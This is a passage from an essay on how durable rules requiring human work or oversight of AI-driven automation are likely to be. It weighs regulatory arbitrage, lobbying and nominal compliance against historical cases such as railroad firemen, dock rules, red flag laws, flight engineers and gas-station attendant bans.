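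So far, the Census figures fit the prediction of slow adoption, as most American firms that use AI use it to assist their staff. But *The AI Layoff Trap* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both argue that firms won't restrain themselves when the harm falls on others, and that a charge or rule that applies to every firm can restrain them. The remaining danger is that firms evade the rule, get it changed, or leave it in place but without effect.

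### Moving the work

California long barred driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, while Texas allowed them. Aurora and several competitors concentrated on Texas, and in April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would allow them too. This looks like a small version of Critch's story, in which firms gather where the rules are loosest and stricter places then relax theirs. But Texas's busy freight routes and mild weather also attracted firms.

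The developers moved their testing and first customers to Texas, but that didn't let them carry freight from Fresno to Los Angeles. Companies can escape a rule more easily when the customer receives only a finished product, such as a film, a set of accounts or a piece of software, than when the service has to take place where the customer is. A studio abroad could have AI write a script and then stream the film in California. For the same reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that an automation tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad. They suggest an international agreement or a charge on imports, like those some governments apply to carbon emissions.

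A state can still apply its rules to its residents' claims wherever the insurer's software runs. Inspecting work done elsewhere is harder than inspecting a local office, but the state can revoke the license of an insurer that doesn't comply.

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. If the compact set binding rules for companies and most large economies joined, firms would have fewer places to move to avoid such rules. It is still only a proposal, and a principle that humans stay in control wouldn't by itself set how many claims one handler may approve in a day. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, Fortune reported,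 so the United States might not join a strict agreement.

### Changing the rule

The largest American campaign against AI rules has tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. The provision might have suspended California's rule that a doctor or other qualified professional must make any decision to deny medical care. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

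Senator Ted Cruz called for a moratorium again that September, according to *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025). Lyons opposes special liability rules for AI, arguing that they discourage its use and favor rich companies over startups and nonprofits. In December 2025, after Congress had left a similar provision out of its annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

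The newsletter Transformer reported that by December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. A national rule could even strengthen regulation as a brake, since it would bind competitors in all 50 states. The risk is a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them.

The AI industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta also set up political groups. Anthropic took a different side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

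These sums fit the prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms will spend more on politics as they have more to gain from AI. They don't yet show that the spending works, given the 99–1 vote. Most of the money has come from AI developers and has gone into fights over rules for developers. The companies that would save money by replacing claims handlers or nurses are mostly insurers and hospitals, which have different lobbyists and different rules to fight.

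Policymakers and commentators cite competition as a reason to change rules. The European Commission presented its delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules partly as a way to help European businesses compete, although the technical standards that firms needed were also late. City Journal's *"Pro-Worker AI" Means Deregulation* argues for weaker labor protections because workers compete with machines. In its hypothetical example, a New York paralegal earns $80,000 a year, and the employer pays roughly 40% more for taxes, insurance and required benefits. An AI legal assistant costs $14,400 per lawyer, with none of these added costs. The article recommends making some benefits optional and reducing the influence of unions, and it opposes taxes on automation.

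Suppose the paralegal serves five lawyers. The software for all five costs $72,000, and the paralegal costs $112,000 with the required extras or $80,000 without them. Deregulation would remove $32,000 of the $40,000 difference, which might well save the job for a while. If the software could do all the paralegal's work and its price fell by half, the paralegal would have to accept $36,000 to match it. Workers would have given up their protections and would still have to take a pay cut each time AI got cheaper.

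### Obeying on paper

A firm that can't move beyond a rule's reach or get it repealed may still be able to comply in name only. Suppose the law now requires both insurers to have a person approve every claim decision. A has its staff decide each claim, at a cost of $40. B lets AI decide and pays a person $1.20 to spend 72 seconds signing off, which brings its total to $23.20. B keeps $16.80 of its $18 advantage, so the honest insurer is at a disadvantage even though the rule covers the whole market, and an inspector who counts signatures will find nothing wrong.

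Better AI may increase this temptation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. An employer would have to pay people a great deal to look for mistakes they would rarely find.

Courts could make empty compliance less attractive. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta comparing Spanish and French law. Silva Urdaneta argues that a signature shouldn't settle who was at fault. A court should ask whether the person was really able to control the AI-assisted process and whether they used that ability. If courts took this approach, the insurer couldn't simply point to the handler's signature when a customer sued.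 But courts would ask this only after somebody had been harmed and sued, so liability alone wouldn't expose a department whose AI rarely made mistakes.

### What a lasting brake needs

A brake should withstand competition best when it covers every competitor, the service has to take place near the customer, compliance is easy to check, and some group gains from enforcing it. Few existing rules meet all four conditions.

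| Rule | Covers every competitor | Tied to a place | Cheap to check | Who gains from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dockworker for each added crane | Nearly, along the US East and Gulf coasts | Yes | Yes, by counting | Dockworkers |
| Qualified professional decides medical denials in California | No | Yes | Only with test cases | Patients and doctors |
| Full writer's fee despite an AI draft | Only studios that signed | No | Partly | Screenwriters |
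| Human director | Corporations but not LLCs | No | Yes, but only the name | Hardly anyone |

Gaps in a rule's reach can be easy to miss. California's rule on medical denials binds health insurers, but federal law largely exempts health plans from state insurance rules when employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves. Such plans cover well over half of Americans who get health insurance through work. A rule also has to cover substitutes, and Illinois's therapy law doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots.

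Checking is easy when an inspector can count something, such as workers, cranes or files per day. Finding out whether a person actually makes the decisions takes more effort, but could still cost little. If a regulator planted 200 wrong refusals in an insurer's files each year, at $50 each, it would spend $10,000 and learn what share of errors the reviewers catch, to within about seven percentage points. An insurer that only collects reviewers' signatures saves $16.8 million on a million claims, so the penalty for failing the test would have to be large.

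Enforcement also depends on someone having a reason to check whether companies comply. Dockworkers lose wages if a port adds a crane without a worker, so their union has a strong reason to complain at once. A policyholder who might have a claim in ten years has much less reason to watch how an insurer reviews its files. Competitors could do the checking instead. An insurer that pays $40 a claim to obey the rule loses business to one that pays $23.20 for signatures without real review, and would gladly report it. But it would need to know how many planted errors its rival's reviewers had missed, so regulators would have to publish each company's results by name.

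## How long did earlier brakes on automation last?

Most rules that limit AI are only a few years old, so nobody can yet say how long they will last. But people won rules protecting jobs from machines long before AI, and several of those rules have since ended. Each rule's lifespan should be measured both from the day it began and from the point when employers or customers seriously pressed to end it. Before then, a rule may survive only because it burdens them too little to be worth fighting.

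### A fireman with no fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shoveled coal and tended the fire. A diesel has no fire, but in February 1937 most American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985) gives the railroads' explanation that the concession cost them next to nothing because they had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels.

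By 1956 diesels had replaced most steam locomotives, and the railroads wanted to withdraw the concession. They proposed to decide for themselves where to use firemen, then dropped the plan and accepted a three-year moratorium. They tried again in 1959. A presidential commission held 96 days of hearings and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations". The union rejected the commission's advice. Congress imposed binding arbitration in August 1963, when a national strike was close.

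The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), active firemen with more than ten years' service kept a job for life, and those with at least two years could claim a comparable job. Newer firemen got severance pay. About 18,000 firemen left, and the railroads paid about $36 million in separation benefits, or $2,000 per departure. The railroads had estimated that all their unnecessary work rules, including those for firemen, cost $500 million a year, according to Time's *Public Policy*.

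For most of these jobs, the rule lasted 26 years after the 1937 agreement, but only seven after the railroads first tried to end it. The remaining jobs took much longer to disappear. The union struck again in 1970, and a 1972 agreement turned the fireman's job largely into training for future engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* reported that about 5,000 firemen's jobs were left in 1985. The union still argued that a second person kept watch, made running repairs and could take over in an emergency.

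Presidential Emergency Board No. 208 disagreed and recommended phasing out the fireman's job as firemen left or retired. It found no safety reason to wait and pointed out that trucks were steadily taking freight from the railroads. A railroad can't move its track to a state with looser rules, but its customers can ship by road.

### Dockworkers and printers who sold their rules

On the West Coast docks, rules from the 1930s limited a sling load to 2,100 pounds. Other rules set how many people worked in a ship's hold and how often they handled the same goods. When cargo arrived stacked on a pallet, workers might have to set it on the dock, take it off the pallet and stack it back on before loading it.

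The dockworkers' union decided in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, explains that trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo from ships. The union's leaders also thought change was inevitable and feared that the government might impose worse terms if they resisted.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) required employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. In return, employers could bring in labor-saving machinery and cut the usual eight workers in the hold to four. The fund guaranteed registered dockworkers a minimum weekly income if the new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade declined. It also paid for early retirement.

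Once compensation protected its members, the union stopped resisting automation and wanted the machines sooner. It complained that employers were getting more work out of people instead of mechanizing, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other equipment, according to Air Freight News.

Employers paid little into the funds compared with what they saved on labor. Between 1960 and 1977, the hours worked on West Coast cargo fell from 23.8 million to 12.0 million a year, while the tonnage nearly tripled. Keesling estimated the labor savings since 1960 at about $4.1 billion, and the 1960 fund and its $34.5 million successor together equaled less than 2% of that. But shipping companies also had to buy the cranes and container ships, and dockworkers shared in the gains through their wages. Labor costs per hour rose from $4.13 to $15.53, while American consumer prices roughly doubled.

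The sale settled the dispute only temporarily. The 1966 contract dropped the income guarantee, and in 1971 the union began a strike, partly over who would handle containers, that closed the ports for 134 days. The union won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, financed by a charge of one dollar a ton on some container cargo.

New York's newspaper printers held out longer before they made a deal. Their 1962–63 strike shut seven newspapers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business, according to *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012). When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said the paper couldn't afford that and gave up the computer, according to Time's *Unions*.

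When the printers struck the Daily News in May 1974, they discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without them. That July they agreed to let the News and the New York Times automate typesetting. In exchange, 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes received job security, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time's *The Press*). In July 1978 the Times retired its 160 Linotypes, machines that cast lines of type from molten metal.

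The deal was remarkable for a union whose strikes had just lost much of their force. The publishers probably preferred a calm changeover to another long dispute, and they could wait for their savings. A newspaper that can't dismiss 810 printers saves their wages only as they retire or accept money to leave, but it doesn't have to replace them. Freeman, in *Working-Class New York*, found this pattern across the city's trades in the 1950s and 1960s, when unions had some success protecting their members' jobs but less preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

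### Walking ahead of the engine

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a steam-powered road vehicle. One had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn horse riders and signal the driver (Futility Closet, *Red Flag Laws*, 2021). The act also limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Steam engines frightened horses, but the act also followed intense lobbying by railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages, according to *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*.

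The rule that someone had to walk ahead of a vehicle hurt owners much more by limiting their speed than by making them pay the walker. A vehicle that has to stay behind a pedestrian can't be faster than a horse, so the rule removed the main reason to own one.

Britain required a person with a flag to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles, and Parliament loosened this rule in stages. In 1878 it dropped the flag and let the person walk 20 yards ahead, and in 1896 it exempted vehicles weighing less than three tons, according to *Locomotive Acts*. The rule had lasted 31 years, but for most of that time it applied to heavy traction engines. It covered every road in Britain but couldn't stop carmakers abroad from getting ahead. Light French and German cars reached Britain in small numbers only in the early 1890s, and they created pressure to lift restrictions that were holding back a British motor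 industry. The exemption followed within about five years.

### Two pilots and no flight engineer

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From 1948, American rules required one on four-engine airliners above a certain weight. In 1965 regulators replaced the weight limit with an assessment of each cockpit's workload. The pilots' union still kept a third person in the cockpit of some Boeing 737s, which two pilots could fly. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of jets safely, and manufacturers designed later models without a flight engineer's post.

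Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly long stretches at cruising altitude while the other sleeps. They told EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that cockpits were already automated enough for this. A later step would put a single pilot in charge from takeoff to landing. Pilots' unions opposed both ideas.

EASA began studying single-pilot operations in 2021. It concluded that with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends any change. As a result, Airbus's advanced automation projects may stay at the research stage for years, according to Dubois in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

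The two-pilot rule is often cited as a brake that lasts, but it has faced serious pressure for only about five years. Part of the delay comes from inadequate technology rather than from a brake. The brake is the burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to remove the second pilot. If a future cockpit meets the standard, the safety argument for the second pilot will disappear, as it did for the flight engineer.

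### Gas pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, citing the danger of letting customers handle fuel. Fortune (2015) noted that some people attribute the law to corruption instead, and The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* describes its origins as thuggish. Established station owners wanted to stop a self-service rival that was undercutting their prices.

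In the late 1960s, nearly half the states banned self-service gas stations. Pumps then became safer, customers began paying by card, and by the early 1990s almost four in five American stations were self-service. Oregon kept its 1951 ban for 72 years. It relaxed the rule in rural areas in 2018, and its governor signed a full repeal in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

A shortage of workers helped end Oregon's ban on self-service gas. Fuel companies said they couldn't find enough attendants, and a grocery trade group said most stations had already closed half their pumps for lack of staff, according to Boing Boing's *Oregon motorists can soon pump their own gas, ending decades-long ban* (2023). The repeal still protects some jobs. Stations must offer an attendant at no fewer than half of their pumps, according to CBS News' *New Jersey becomes only state where you can't pump your own gas*, and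 they can't charge less for self-service, which could draw drivers away from the attendants.

New Jersey is now the only state that bans drivers from pumping their own gas. Station owners supported a 2022 bill to end the ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022), and a senator introduced another in January 2026 (LegiPlex's *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act*, 2026). But 73% of residents don't want to pump their own gas, according to a Rutgers poll cited in News 12 New Jersey's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state where residents can't pump their own gas*. The state's announcement on April 1, 2026 that it was lifting the ban immediately was an April Fools' joke (Econlife's *Full Service Gasoline Stations*, 2026).

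New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline may survive because it costs each driver little. If an attendant costs $18 an hour and fills 15 cars in that time (invented figures), each driver pays $1.20 more. Gasoline is also cheaper in New Jersey than in New York or Pennsylvania, so drivers have little reason to notice the charge or to leave the state to avoid it. Safety can't explain the ban's survival, since drivers in the other 49 states fill their own tanks.

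### Technologies that countries turned down

Sometimes a society declines a technology altogether. The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to learn how people might treat dangerous AI. The group looks for actors who could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases it has investigated and eleven plausible ones it hasn't, including airships, fracking and human genetic engineering.

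Geoengineering involves the largest sums. Reflecting some sunlight back into space might prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. But a company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, so it isn't clear that anyone gave up a profit. Researchers' taboo on the subject was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years.

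In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. The ethics boards that review trials take the blame if a volunteer dies, but not if people die while waiting for a vaccine, so they have a strong reason to refuse. Society lost a great deal from the delay, but Pfizer and Moderna may have lost much less because demand for their vaccines was not about to disappear.

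Nuclear power is the strongest of the three cases because utilities can sell the electricity. Some countries have given up tens of billions of dollars a year by banning or restricting it. But much of the benefit would have been cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for, and a country that bans reactors can import nuclear electricity from a neighbor. Such bans can also end, as in Belgium, which passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power and repealed it in 2025.

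In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa acknowledges that he can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He says the biggest reason to doubt the cases is the uncertainty about who would have gained. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. An insurer that saves $36 on each claim by using AI can certainly capture that value.

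Korzekwa also argues that restrictions on nuclear power kept it expensive because the industry built fewer plants and learned less from them. A limit on AI in claims departments would probably do much less to keep AI expensive, because developers could keep improving the same models through their use in other industries. The savings denied to insurers would keep growing.

### What the longest-lasting rules had in common

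The table leaves out the AI Impacts cases, most of which concern whole technologies rather than jobs. The counts of years under pressure are approximate, because no single event marks when pressure becomes serious.

| Rule | In force | Total years | Years under serious pressure | Could customers or work go elsewhere? | Compensation for the displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireman on US freight and yard diesels | 1937–1963 for most jobs | 26 | 7 | Yes, to trucks | Lifetime jobs, other posts or severance |
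| Printers' control over typesetting in New York | 1962–1974 | 12 | 12 | Partly, to other news media | Guaranteed jobs |
| West Coast dock rules | 1937–1960 | 23 | 3 | Yes, to trucks and trains | Income guarantee and early pensions |
| Person walking ahead of light vehicles in Britain | 1865–1896 | 31 | About 5 | Carmaking could develop abroad | None |
| Flight engineer on large US airliners | 1948 to the early 1980s, partly by union contract | About 33 | About 16 | Hardly | Varied by airline |
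| Gas station attendant in Oregon | 1951–2023 | 72 | At least 30 | Hardly | Half of pumps keep attended service |
| Gas station attendant in New Jersey | Since 1949 | 77 so far | At least 30 | Hardly | Not applicable |
| Two pilots on large airliners | Since at least the 1960s | About 60 so far | About 5 | Hardly | Not applicable |

Four of the six rules that gave way did so within a dozen years of coming under serious pressure, although most had existed for decades by then. A rule's age therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it will last once the machine is good enough to replace people. A requirement that a person approve insurance refusals could look secure for ten years only because no insurer had much to gain by ending it.

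A rule could cover most of an industry and still fail. The firemen's agreement bound nearly every railroad but no trucking company, and the dock rules applied along the whole coast but not on the highways beside it. A rule is also more likely to last if the service is local, but only where customers have no substitute. A driver in Newark has to buy gasoline nearby, while a shipper in Chicago can choose between a train and a truck. This fits the earlier argument that a lasting rule has to cover every competitor, including those that sell a different product for the same purpose.

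Nearly all of these rules had a safety argument behind them, so having one is little help in predicting how long a rule lasted. Whether outside investigators accepted the argument mattered more. Official inquiries rejected the case for locomotive firemen from the early 1960s onward, and the job declined. The European inquiry found that a second pilot still mattered, and the rule stayed. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas is the exception. It has remained even though its safety argument no longer holds, partly because of support from drivers who like the service.

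Compensation made rules against automation easier to end because it gave an income to the people who could have blocked the machines. The payments protected those people well but did little for the workers who came after them. The East Coast dockworkers' crane rule should do more for newcomers, and employers would have to offer the union a lot to give it up.

The cost to each customer may also matter. If a second pilot costs an airline $200 an hour (an invented figure) and the plane carries 150 people, each passenger pays $1.33 an hour for the extra safety. Few passengers would campaign to save that. But an airline with a million flight hours a year would save $200 million, so the pressure to change the two-pilot rule comes mainly from companies. The same is probably true of a rule requiring human claims handling, which cost $3.60 a year per policy in the earlier example.

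Eight rules are too few to establish any of these patterns, and they are not a random sample. Historians and journalists remember the fireman and the red flag because they seem absurd, and they rarely write about a rule that employers defeated in a month. Other rules may have lasted so long that nobody thinks of them as brakes. The two gasoline bans had much in common, as did the two cockpit rules, so these four rules count as fewer than four independent cases.

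These machines also replaced particular tasks and left people to manage the firm. A fireman could train as an engineer, and a dockworker could learn to drive a crane, though AI might also take the jobs that displaced workers move into. The railroad still needed managers, who negotiated what it owed the workers it no longer had work for. Managers whose jobs are at risk from AI would have a personal reason to slow the change, and they have far more influence inside a company than firemen had.
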